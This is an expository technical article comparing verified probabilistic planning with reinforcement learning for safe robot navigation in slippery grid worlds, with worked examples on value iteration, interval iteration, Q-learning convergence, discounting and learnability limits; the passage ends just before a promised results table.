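# Formal verification versus reinforcement learning for safe navigation in stochastic environments

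## The navigation problem and two ways to solve it

Safe navigation in a stochastic environment means getting a robot from a starting point to a goal without entering a hazard, when the robot's movements have partly random results. Wheels skid and gusts push drones off course, so a controller can't guarantee a particular path, and can at most guarantee some probability of arriving safely.

Engineers build such controllers in two main ways. One is to write a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, including the role of chance, and give it to a verified planner. The planner computes a controller and a proved bound on how often that controller will succeed. This method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from exact descriptions of them. The other way is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called the RL agent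 tries actions, collects numerical rewards and increasingly chooses the actions that have earned the most reward. An RL agent can work without a model, but it usually needs a great many trials, and some may end in the hazard.

### A robot that slips

Much of the research on both approaches uses grid worlds, which are maps of square cells on which a robot moves one cell at a time. A grid world is stochastic when the same command, given in the same cell, can have different outcomes. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a standard test problem for RL programs, a player crosses a sheet of ice with holes in it. The smallest version is a grid of 4 by 4 cells. Because the ice is slippery, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two sideways directions with probability 1/3, according to Gym's *Frozen Lake*, the older documentation of the same problem. The slip probability,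 which is the chance that a move goes in an unintended direction, is therefore 2/3.

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state; a set of actions; a function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and each action available there; and labels, such as "goal" or "hazard", that mark certain states. On a grid, the state is normally the robot's cell and the actions are compass moves. "Markov" means that the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. If a wheel that had slipped once were more likely to slip again, the modeller would have to add the wheel's condition to the state.

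A policy is a rule that sets which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability of taking each action. In general, a policy can depend on the robot's whole history. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a policy without memory or randomness is enough when the task is only to maximize the probability of reaching a target.

A small example, the two-route grid, makes all this concrete:

```
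L3   L4   L5   L6   L7
L2   ##   ##   ##   L8
L1   ##   ##   ##   L9
S    A    B    C    G
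##   H    H    ##   ##
```

The robot starts at S and must reach G. Cells marked H are hazards, and ## is wall. Both corridors are one-way, so the robot's only choice is at S. The short route goes east through A, B and C and takes 4 moves. The moves out of A and B run beside a hazard, and on each one the robot slips into the hazard with probability 0.1. All other moves always succeed. The long route goes north through L1 to L9, takes 10 moves and never passes a hazard. Entering a hazard ends the trial, so the two H cells can count as one state, which gives the MDP 15 states.

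A policy's success probability is the exact probability that it reaches the goal without first entering a hazard. This is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 for the short route and 1 for the long route. A policy that flips a fair coin at S to choose between them has a success probability of 0.905, the average of the two.

### The requirement as a query

The task is to reach the goal and stay out of the hazard until then, which researchers call a reach-avoid property. They analyse it with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates, over all reachable states, the probability that an MDP or a fixed policy satisfies a property. Two model checkers, PRISM and Storm, are often used in this field. PRISM reads a model in its own small language and a property in temporal logic (a notation for statements about how events unfold over time), then analyses the property by exhaustive search and numerical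 solution. Storm does the same kind of work and has a Python interface. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's workflow as building the model, solving the resulting equations, and producing diagnostic output such as the optimal policy.

With the cells numbered so that A is 1, B is 2 and the hazard is 14, the PRISM command for the move out of A is:

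`[east] s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=2) + 0.1 : (s'=14);`

The action stands in the brackets, the condition under which it is available comes before the arrow, and each outcome after the arrow carries its probability. The property looks like this (PRISM's own files put the labels in quotation marks):

`Pmax=? [ !hazard U goal ]`

In this query, `P` means "the probability", `max` means "the largest, over all policies" and `=?` means "compute the number". The square brackets hold the condition that a path must meet, with `!` for "not" and `U` for "until". The whole query means "compute the largest probability, over all policies, that the robot stays out of hazards until it reaches the goal". On the two-route grid, this probability is 1, and the robot achieves it by taking the long route.

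"Until" is stricter in this notation than in ordinary English. PRISM's *The P operator* defines it so that the path must eventually reach the goal, which means a robot that stays safe forever by never moving fails the property. For an MDP, PRISM also treats a bound such as `P>=0.9 [ !hazard U goal ]` as a claim about every policy. The property is therefore false for the two-route grid, because the short route has a success probability below 0.9, even though another policy succeeds with probability 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes that a bound holds for every policy, from synthesis, which finds one policy that meets it. Navigation is mostly a synthesis problem.

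A deadline changes the picture. `U<=8` means that the goal must come within 8 moves, and under

`Pmax=? [ !hazard U<=8 goal ]`

the long route scores 0, because it needs 10 moves. The short route still scores 0.81 and is now the best choice. So the "safest" policy depends on exactly what the requirement is, even on a map this simple.

On slightly richer maps, the best action can also depend on the time left. PRISM's tutorial *Robot navigation*, which uses a 3 by 2 grid, includes an exercise on this. From one cell, moving west reaches a goal cell with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Moving east always leads to a neighbouring cell, from which moving north reaches another goal cell with probability 0.9. With one move left, only moving west can reach a goal. With two moves left, going east then north is better, because it succeeds with probability 0.9, while trying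 west twice succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The best policy for a deadline therefore has to track the number of moves left.

### Computing a policy from the model

PRISM's default method for MDPs, according to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, is value iteration. It works in rounds: each round recalculates every state's value from those of the states that can come next, and the rounds go on until the numbers settle. For a reach-avoid property the value x(s) of a state is the best probability of success from there. The goal has value 1 throughout and the hazard 0. All other states start at 0, and each round applies the rule

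new x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · old x(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability of moving to s′ when the robot takes action a in s, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

In round 1 only the goal's neighbours, C and L9, change, and both rise to 1. In round 2 the value of B becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and on the long route L8 rises to 1. In round 3 the value of A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In round 4 the value of the start changes for the first time, to the larger of A's 0.81 and L1's 0. In each round, one more cell on the long route rises to 1.

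| Round | C | B | A | L1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

Round 11 changes nothing, and the computation stops. The policy follows directly from the values: in each state, take the action that attains the maximum, which at S is now north. (PRISM and Storm also search the model's graph beforehand for states whose answer is plainly 0 or 1, so on a grid this small they would do less arithmetic than the table shows.)

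The value of a state after k rounds is the best probability of success within k moves, so a query with a deadline of k moves needs exactly k rounds. The answer to the 8-move query is the entry for S in round 8, which is still 0.81. Without a deadline, the program needs a rule for when to stop. The value of S stays at 0.81 from round 4 to round 9, so a program that checked only the start cell would stop too early and send the robot past the hazard. PRISM compares the values of all states between rounds and by default stops when the largest relative change drops below one in a million. This works here because some cell on the long route changes in every round up to the tenth, but on other models the same test can stop too early.

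Solving an MDP of modest size is fast. Volk and colleagues' example is a children's board game modeled as an MDP with 22,469 states, which Storm solved by value iteration in 0.015 seconds.

### Learning a policy from trials

An RL agent learns about the hazard by falling into it, because it is not given the number 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes "planning", which requires an explicit model of the environment, from "learning", which uses only samples. Each sample records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state.

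The classic algorithm is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the target, which is a new estimate of the move's value, and the estimate already in the table. If s′ ends the trial, there is no future reward to add, so the target is r.

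Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, as in Frozen Lake, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot is in A, where the entry for moving east is 0.80. It tries to move east and slips into the hazard. The reward is 0 and the trial is over, so the target is 0 and the entry drops to 0.80 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.72. On the next trial, the robot moves safely from A to B. If the best entry for B is 0.89, the target is 0.99 × 0.89 ≈ 0.88, and the entry rises to about 0.736. If B's best entry stays at 0.89, it takes seven safe passes to undo the one slip.

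The learning rate η sets how far a single sample moves an entry. At η = 1, each entry would reflect only the last trial, so after a slip the agent would rate the move out of A as worthless. A small η averages over many trials, so the table comes to reflect the 0.1 without anyone supplying it, but learning is slower. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so a goal ten moves away counts for a little less than one four moves away. With γ = 1 and these rewards, the best entry in each row of a correct table would equal the best success probability from that cell. This doesn't hold for a smaller γ, and setting γ too low can even make the riskier route look better.

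The third ingredient is exploration. An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never try the long route. The standard remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-entry action otherwise. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), practitioners usually lower ε during training from 1 to a small value such as 0.05.

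How quickly ε falls matters a good deal on the two-route grid. Murphy traces Q-learning along a corridor of three cells, where the reward at the end takes three episodes to affect the first cell because each update carries value back by only one move. By the same logic, the entry for going east from S cannot rise above 0 before the fourth trip along the short route, and the entry for going north cannot do so before the tenth trip along the long one. The agent therefore tends to favour the short route first. If ε has already dropped to 0.05 by then, only one trial in 40 goes north, and ten such trips take about 400 trials. Ten trips is a bare minimum, since at η = 0.1 the first value to reach S would be tiny.

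A table works for 15 cells but not for camera images, because the robot may never see the same state twice. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable weights that takes the state as input and returns an estimated value for each action. Instead of changing one table entry, deep Q-learning adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and the same target used in tabular Q-learning, usually over a batch of stored past transitions. Murphy credits this design, the deep Q-network or DQN, with training agents that outperformed humans on various Atari games from screen images. Other deep methods skip the values and train a network to output the action itself. With a network, experience in one state carries over to similar ones, but an update for one state can also spoil the estimates for others, and training can become unstable in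 ways that a table avoids. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add that the resulting policies are hard to interpret and often generalise poorly to situations outside their training data.

### What a comparison measures

Studies that set the two approaches side by side look at success, convergence and constraint satisfaction, and each of these words hides a choice.

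Success can mean the success probability, which is exact, or the success rate, which is the fraction of simulated or real trials that reached the goal safely. The rate only estimates the probability, so 100 trials of the short route could plausibly produce anywhere from 73 to 89 successes.

Value convergence means that the computed or learned values are within a stated distance of the optimal ones. An agent can have a good policy well before that. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is about 0.91 for going north from S and about 0.79 for going east. An agent whose table holds 0.82 for north and 0.79 for east already picks the right route every time, even though its value for north is about 0.09 too low.

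Constraint satisfaction concerns violations, which are entries into a hazard or breaches of another stated limit. A route can fail without a violation. For example, under the 8-move deadline, the long route has a probability of 0 for both success and violation. Violations during training need a separate count. A planner evaluates bad routes by calculation, without taking them, but an agent that explores at random for its first 1,000 trials on the two-route grid will take the short route about 500 times and enter the hazard about 95 times, however good its final policy is. These entries do no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot they may rule the method out unless something such as a shield, a component computed from a model, blocks the riskiest actions.

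The two methods also start from very different information. The planner gets every transition probability and the requirement itself as a formula. The agent gets samples and a reward that its designer hopes will lead to the same behaviour. But the planner's proof covers only its model, which may differ from the real environment. If the model puts the slip probability beside the hazard at 0.1 and the true value is 0.2, the short route succeeds with probability 0.64. Such differences can have a large effect. When Volk and colleagues let each die probability in their board game vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning, which had been 0.63, ranged from 0.43 to 0.80.

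### Why researchers use grids

A grid is a poor likeness of a warehouse or a street, but it allows the exact success probability to be calculated for every policy, not just the optimal one. Once a policy fixes the action in each state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with random transitions but no choices. Solving a set of linear equations, one per state, then gives the success probability. Volk and colleagues do this for the policy that is best for winning their board game. They find that it picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy aimed only at picking cherries.

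The calculation is the same however the policy was produced. To assess a trained agent on the two-route grid, a researcher records the action its table or network selects in each cell, enters those actions in the model and solves it. The result has no sampling error, and the researcher can compare it with the best possible result, computed by value iteration.

The method requires listing the states, which quickly becomes hard. If five obstacles move among the same 15 positions as the robot, the model grows from 15 states to more than 11 million.

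## What theory guarantees for each method

A planner can prove, after a finite computation, that the best success probability in its model lies between two numbers, whereas the theorem for Q-learning describes what its table of values converges to if training never stops. Both guarantees have conditions that are easy to break without noticing. For a planner, the weak point is the stopping rule.

### When value iteration can stop

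Suppose a robot is stuck on a patch of ice. On each move it stays put with probability 0.999, slides to the goal with probability 0.0005 and slides into the hazard with probability 0.0005. It will eventually leave the patch, and the two exits are equally likely, so its probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for the patch and raises it to 0.0005 in the first round. A program that stops once no value changes by more than 0.001 will stop there and report 0.0005, a thousandth of the true value. The change is small only because the robot rarely leaves the patch, and how rarely it leaves doesn't affect which exit it takes.

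Tightening the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because no threshold is small enough for every model, as Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. PRISM's default test, a relative change below one in a million, would run for about 6,900 rounds on this patch and stop at 0.4995, with a relative error a thousand times the threshold. If each exit had a probability of one in a billion, the same test would stop after about a million rounds at 0.001. Searching the graph beforehand doesn't help either, since the answer is neither 0 nor 1. The threshold also matters on ordinary models. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision from one in a million to 0.1, Storm computed the best chance of winning their board game as 0.58 instead of 0.63.

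In 2014 Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege published a remedy called interval iteration, which runs two copies of value iteration side by side. One copy starts every undecided state at 0 and rises, while the other starts every undecided state at 1 and falls. The true probability always lies between them, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough, however slowly the values are moving. On the patch of ice the bounds close in like this:

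| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 5,000 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| 6,905 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The method also handles the plateau on the two-route grid, where the value of S stays at 0.81 from round 4 to round 9. The upper bound for S is 1 during those rounds, so the gap of 0.19 keeps the program running until round 10, when the lower bound also reaches 1.

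Interval iteration needs a preprocessing step when the robot can move back and forth forever, because the upper bound on its success probability can otherwise stay at 1. Suppose two adjoining cells have safe moves between them and one exit, which leads to the goal or the hazard with probability 0.5 each. The best success probability is 0.5, but both cells' upper bounds start at 1 and stay there, because in every round each cell can take its bound from the other. A set of states like this, in which the robot can stay forever by choosing the right moves, is called an end component. To compute the largest probability, the program merges each end component into a single state and deletes the moves that stay inside it. In the example, this leaves only the exit, and the upper bound drops to 0.5 in one round. Most navigation models need this step because a grid on which the robot can safely turn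 around has end components.

After the merging, Haddad and Monmege can bound the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model and I the number of moves within which every policy has some chance of ending the trial, from any state. The gap is at most ε after

I × ⌈ log ε / log(1 − ηᴵ) ⌉

rounds. On the two-route grid η is 0.1 and I is 10, so for a gap of one in a million the formula gives about 1.4 trillion rounds. Interval iteration actually needs 10. The bound proves that the method finishes, but it's useless for predicting when, and Kohlen and colleagues likewise report that most models converge much faster than it suggests.

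### Three strengths of "verified"

People use "verified" for answers with guarantees of quite different strength. At a minimum, the method should be sound, meaning that someone has proved its error bounds correct. Soundness adds little computation time on small models. On the board game, Volk and colleagues found that optimistic value iteration, a sound method, took only 0.003 seconds longer than Storm's ordinary value iteration, and the two answers agreed to six decimal places.

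A proof on paper does not rule out mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues mention a published sound algorithm whose pseudocode had a subtle omission, which causes problems on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set, and a model checker whose interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a model checker can go wrong: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, rounding errors, and faults in outside software such as commercial equation solvers.

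Their answer is a certificate, a short proof that accompanies the result and that a separate, simpler program can check. To certify upper bounds, the model checker supplies one number for each state, and the checking program applies a single round of value iteration to them. If no number goes up, every number is at least as large as the true probability. This works because value iteration from 0 starts below these numbers, and a round that doesn't raise any of them can't lift lower values above them. For the patch of ice, 0.5 passes, since 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.0005 = 0.5. A looser upper bound of 0.6 also passes, because the round lowers it to 0.5999, but 0.4 fails because the round raises it to 0.4001.

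A certificate for a lower bound must also give each state a distance to the goal, measured using only actions that support the claimed values. Without these distances, the check would accept any list that a round doesn't lower, including one that gives the two pacing cells a success probability of 1. With them, that list fails, because the exit supports only 0.5 and so no permitted path leads from the pacing cells to the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues built certificates into Storm and used them to certify the reference answers of the benchmark set. They proved the checking program correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can confirm every step.

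The most ambitious option is to prove the solver correct. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration in Isabelle/HOL, from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code that a compiler turns into machine instructions. Computers store most numbers with a small rounding error, so the code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Rounding can then widen the interval but never exclude the true value. On 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states, the verified solver was about as fast as unverified ones. The program that reads in the model, the conversion of its probabilities and the merging of end components still lack proofs. The proof for the low-level code shows that the bounds are correct but not that rounded bounds always meet, although they did on every benchmark.

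Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) earlier covered discounted rewards, the kind of objective that most RL agents have. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, they proved four solvers correct in Isabelle/HOL and corrected an error in a textbook proof. In discounted problems, the simple stopping rule is safe if it accounts for the discount. If the last round changed no value by more than δ, all values are within γδ/(1 − γ) of the optimum, which is 99δ for γ = 0.99. For γ = 1, as in a query about success probability, the formula gives no bound. Because their solvers used exact arithmetic, which is slow, they had a fast unproved program do nearly all the rounds and the proved one do the last, which is similar to checking a certificate.

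Guarantees are weaker for larger models. A factored MDP describes a state by several variables, such as the position of each obstacle, to avoid listing every combination. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) proved an algorithm for such models correct, except for one step that they leave to an outside solver and check with certificates. The algorithm approximates the values by a weighted sum of simple functions. Once the weights stop changing, its values differ from the optimal values by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times a measured error. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, that multiplier is 198, so the bound is useful only if the measured error is very small.

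### When Q-learning converges

Q-learning's table converges to the correct values under two conditions. First, the agent must try every available action in every reachable state infinitely often, as Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) state in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. Second, if ηₙ is the learning rate at an entry's n-th update, the usual proof requires the sum of the ηₙ to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite.

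The requirement on the sum lets an entry move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and the one on the squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. A constant rate violates the requirement on the squares. At η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the entry for moving east from B keeps fluctuating around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, however long training lasts. With ηₙ = 1/n, the entry is a plain average of all its targets, and once the targets have settled, the standard deviation is about 0.03 after 100 visits and 0.003 after 10,000. A rate of 1/n² falls too fast, so the entry can get stuck at a wrong value. Georgiev and colleagues use a rate of 1/n^ω in some of their tests, which meets both requirements when 0.5 < ω ≤ 1. Many practical programs keep the rate constant anyway, because old targets, computed when the rest of the table was still wrong, distort an average for a long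 time.

The exploration condition rules out some common schedules. If ε stays at 0.05, the agent keeps trying the long route forever. If ε is 1/t on trial t, the agent also keeps trying it, but less and less often. But if ε shrinks by 1% after each trial, the agent makes only about 100 random choices at S in total, and about 50 of them go north. If those 50 trips don't propagate enough value back to S, the agent stays on the short route permanently and the theorem doesn't apply.

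The theorem guarantees the right policy in the limit only if the agent takes every action infinitely often, including the move out of A. One in ten of those moves ends in the hazard, so meeting this condition involves infinitely many violations. The theorem also gives no stopping rule. Interval iteration can bound its error only because it has the transition probabilities. Other RL algorithms have finite-sample guarantees for discounted rewards, but the discounted objective may not be the one the designer cares about.

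Setting γ to 1 would make the table estimate success probabilities directly. This works on the two-route grid because every trial ends, but end components are a problem again on maps where the robot can pace back and forth. If the table's entries start at 1 to encourage exploration, each pacing move leads to a cell with an entry of 1, so the move's own entry stays at 1. The robot can then pace forever while the table gives its probability of success as 1.

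With neural networks, even the guarantee in the limit no longer holds. The proof for tables requires that an update to one entry leave the others unchanged, and that each round of updates shrink the largest error, which it does when γ is below 1. Networks don't meet the first condition. A standard textbook example has two states, X and Y, and a "network" with a single weight w that outputs w for X and 2w for Y. The robot moves from X to Y and never receives a reward, so both true values are 0 and the network could represent them perfectly with w = 0. But with γ = 0.99 the target for X is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each update at X multiplies w by 1.098. A hundred of these updates make w more than 11,000 times larger. Updates at Y shrink w, but if X appears six times as often as Y in the training data, w still grows overall.

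Deep Q-learning programs usually compute their targets with an older copy of the network, which they refresh periodically. This makes little difference in the example, since w can nearly double between refreshes if the program trains only on X. Deep RL often works well in practice, but the example shows that no general theorem can guarantee that it will.

### How discounting changes the task

Suppose that training has gone perfectly and the table is exactly right. The agent may still prefer the hazard. On the two-route grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and one factor of γ for every move, the short route is worth 0.81γ⁴ and the long one γ¹⁰. (Q-learning's update doesn't discount the final move, so its table would show both numbers divided by γ, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

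| Discount factor | Short route, 0.81γ⁴ | Long route, γ¹⁰ | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.660 | 0.599 | short |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.904 | long |

The routes tie when γ⁶ = 0.81, at a discount factor of about 0.9655. At lower discount factors, the optimal policy for the agent's objective succeeds with probability 0.81, even though a policy that never fails is available. More training can't fix this, because the policy is already optimal for the objective the designer specified.

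The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the trial continues after each move. An agent with γ = 0.95 acts as if each move had a 5% chance of ending the trial, so it treats six extra moves as more dangerous than two moves beside a hazard. To save six moves, an agent will accept any total risk below 1 − γ⁶, which is 26% at γ = 0.95, 5.9% at 0.99 and 0.6% at 0.999. On any given map, a γ close enough to 1 will rank the routes correctly, but a designer can't work out how close without knowing the slip probabilities, and RL was supposed to remove the need to know them.

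Georgiev and colleagues prove a related result (Proposition 3) for robots that never slip. If one policy reaches the goal and another cycles forever, there are positive move costs and a discount factor γ for which the policy with the lowest discounted cost never reaches the goal. In their example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a row numbered 0 to 5 and must reach cell 5. A move from cell x costs x + 1, so walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall in cell 0 costs 1 per move forever, which is infinite in total but only 1/(1 − γ) after discounting. At γ = 0.9 this is 10, against 11.4 for walking to the goal, so staying at the wall is optimal under discounting. Walking to the goal becomes optimal only if γ is above about 0.916.

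The proposition shows that bad combinations exist, not that discounting usually fails. The two-route grid shows a different failure from the one Georgiev and colleagues describe, because the robot still heads for the goal but takes an avoidable risk. They recommend stating the real cost, such as time or energy, and ending the problem at the goal so no discount is needed.

They also show that maximizing the average reward per move while the robot repeats the task forever can favour a different policy from the one that is best for a single trip. On the two-route grid, if a new trial starts as soon as the last one ends, the short route earns 0.81 per trial in an average of 3.71 moves, or about 0.22 per move. The long route earns only 0.1 per move. An average-reward agent would therefore take the short route, because falling into the hazard only starts a new trial.

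### Putting a limit on violations

An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for entering the hazard. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of λ lowers the value of the short route to 0.660 − 0.167λ, so any penalty above about 0.36 makes the agent choose the long one. But the right size depends on the map, and constrained RL tries to find it automatically. The designer states a limit d on the expected cost, where the cost might be 1 for every hazard entry, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect the limit. The program turns this into one objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

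expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

It then alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and the program raises λ when the cost is above the limit or lowers it, though never below 0, when the cost is under the limit.

On the two-route grid, suppose the limit is 0.05, λ starts at 0, and after each trial the program adds 0.01 × (c − 0.05) to λ, where c is 1 if the robot entered the hazard and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the agent instantly finds the best policy for each λ, which is far better than any real agent can do. While the agent takes the short route, λ rises by an average of 0.0014 per trial, so it reaches 0.36 after about 260 trials, during which the robot enters the hazard about 49 times. After that, λ stays near 0.36 and the agent alternates between routes, taking the short one on about 26% of trials. The long-run average is then 0.26 ×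 0.19 ≈ 0.05 violations per trial, which matches the limit.

Under ideal conditions, the method meets a limit on expected cost at convergence. It offers no protection before then, as the 49 violations show. Even at convergence, this guarantee may apply only to the average over many policies. In this example, each policy produced during training has a violation probability of either 0.19 or 0, so stopping at the wrong moment gives a robot with nearly four times the permitted risk. Keeping the mixture of policies would solve this, but a program that stores only the best action in each state can't represent a random choice at S.

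A limit on expected cost is also different from a limit on the probability of any violation. The two agree when the only cost is an undiscounted 1 for an event that ends the trial. But if the limit is an average of 5 seconds per trial in a danger zone, a policy can meet it by spending 5 seconds there on every trial or 50 seconds there on one trial in ten. Discounting loosens the limit further. If the program discounts costs at γ = 0.95, the short route's expected cost falls from 0.19 to 0.167. A discounted limit of 0.05 then allows the short route on 30% of trials, which makes the true violation probability 0.057.

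### Goals that no agent can be sure of learning

Several RL algorithms accept objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators "eventually", "always" and "until". The planner's own query, such as `!hazard U goal`, can therefore replace the agent's rewards. This removes the distortion from discounting, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a limit on this approach in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*.

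They apply the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a path satisfies it.

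Their counterexample amounts to a robot in front of two levers. One opens the way to the goal and the other drops the robot into a dead end, but each pull works only with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which lever is the good one. In either world, a robot that always pulls the good lever reaches the goal with probability 1. Until a lever has worked at least once, however, the worlds look identical. Any policy's success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy can be within ε of the optimum in both if ε is below 1/2, and the algorithm can do no better than guess. The chance that N pulls all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and half of that must be no more than δ, which gives

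N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 pulls if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples is enough for every environment. Better exploration can't solve this, because the proof also covers an algorithm that can sample any action in any state. When Yang and colleagues ran published LTL algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy as p fell.

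A planner can easily solve the lever problem because its model specifies where each lever leads, and the solution is the same for every p above 0. This advantage comes entirely from being given the model, so a planner that has to estimate its model from samples faces the same bound.

"Reach the goal without entering a hazard" is not finitary, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later. "Never enter a hazard" isn't finitary either. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a negative result for such safety objectives and extended it to average rewards over unlimited time. Q-learning can still solve a particular map, such as the two-route grid, but the theorems show that no number of trials, fixed in advance without knowledge of the map, can make the designer confident that it has.

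One response is to set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 8 moves without entering a hazard" is finitary and therefore learnable. The deadline works because it makes rare events unimportant. If p is one in a million and the robot has 1,000 pulls, even the good lever succeeds with a probability of only about 0.001, so choosing the wrong lever reduces the chance of success by at most that amount. But a deadline can change which policy is best, as it did on the two-route grid.

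Discounted logics build the same idea into the specification language. In geometric LTL, which Michael Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies for a random number of steps, so the distant future matters less, much as it does with discounted rewards. Other methods approach ordinary LTL as a parameter, such as a discount factor, nears its limit. For some of these methods, the learned policy is optimal for the original formula once the parameter passes a critical value, but Yang and colleagues note that this value depends on the transition probabilities. The same obstacle arises on the two-route grid, where only someone who knows the slip probability can tell that γ must be above 0.9655.

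The remaining replies keep the objective and assume some knowledge about the environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least some pₘᵢₙ, the worst case for the levers is known and a finite number of samples is enough. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead use the recurrence time T. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps has entered a set of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice, so the rest of the run reaches no new states. On the two-route grid, where the robot stays at the goal or in the hazard after reaching it, T is about 11 moves. Perez and colleagues show that the number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial once T is included as a parameter.

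A designer who doesn't know T can bound it from the smallest probability, pₘᵢₙ, and the number of states, but the bound is very loose. With 15 states, pₘᵢₙ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 90 quadrillion moves.

Their algorithm also shows that a finite-sample guarantee can allow a robot to enter a hazard many times while it learns. The algorithm counts how often the robot has tried each action in each state, and until the count reaches a threshold, it treats the action as certain to succeed. This optimism leads the robot to try actions it hasn't tested enough. The threshold must be high enough to estimate each transition probability to within ε divided by the number of states and by T, which is about 0.00006 for ε = 0.01 on the two-route grid. By a standard sampling bound, that takes around a billion tries. Both routes look perfect at first, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines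 which one the robot tests first. If it tests the short one first, it makes about a billion moves out of A before abandoning the route, and some 100 million of them end in the hazard.

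## Direct comparisons on grids

Very few published experiments run a planner and a learner on the same slippery grid. The most detailed is by Georgiev and colleagues, who compared Q-learning with value iteration and with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. They used 16 mazes in which the robot moves one cell at a time and must reach the goal in as few moves as possible. Their value iteration runs until the values stop changing, so it is an unverified planner.

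### Mazes without slipping

The first tests had no randomness, and Georgiev and colleagues withheld the map from both sides. Their "model-free Dijkstra" first walks the robot around until it has tried every move from every cell, then computes shortest paths on the map it has built. One try per move is enough, because the same move always has the same result. For the same reason, the Q-learner could use a learning rate of 1. It had up to 1,000 episodes of at most 3,000 moves each, and a run ended early if every value in the table became optimal. These are the averages over 100 runs on Problem 10, a maze whose shortest route takes 64 moves:

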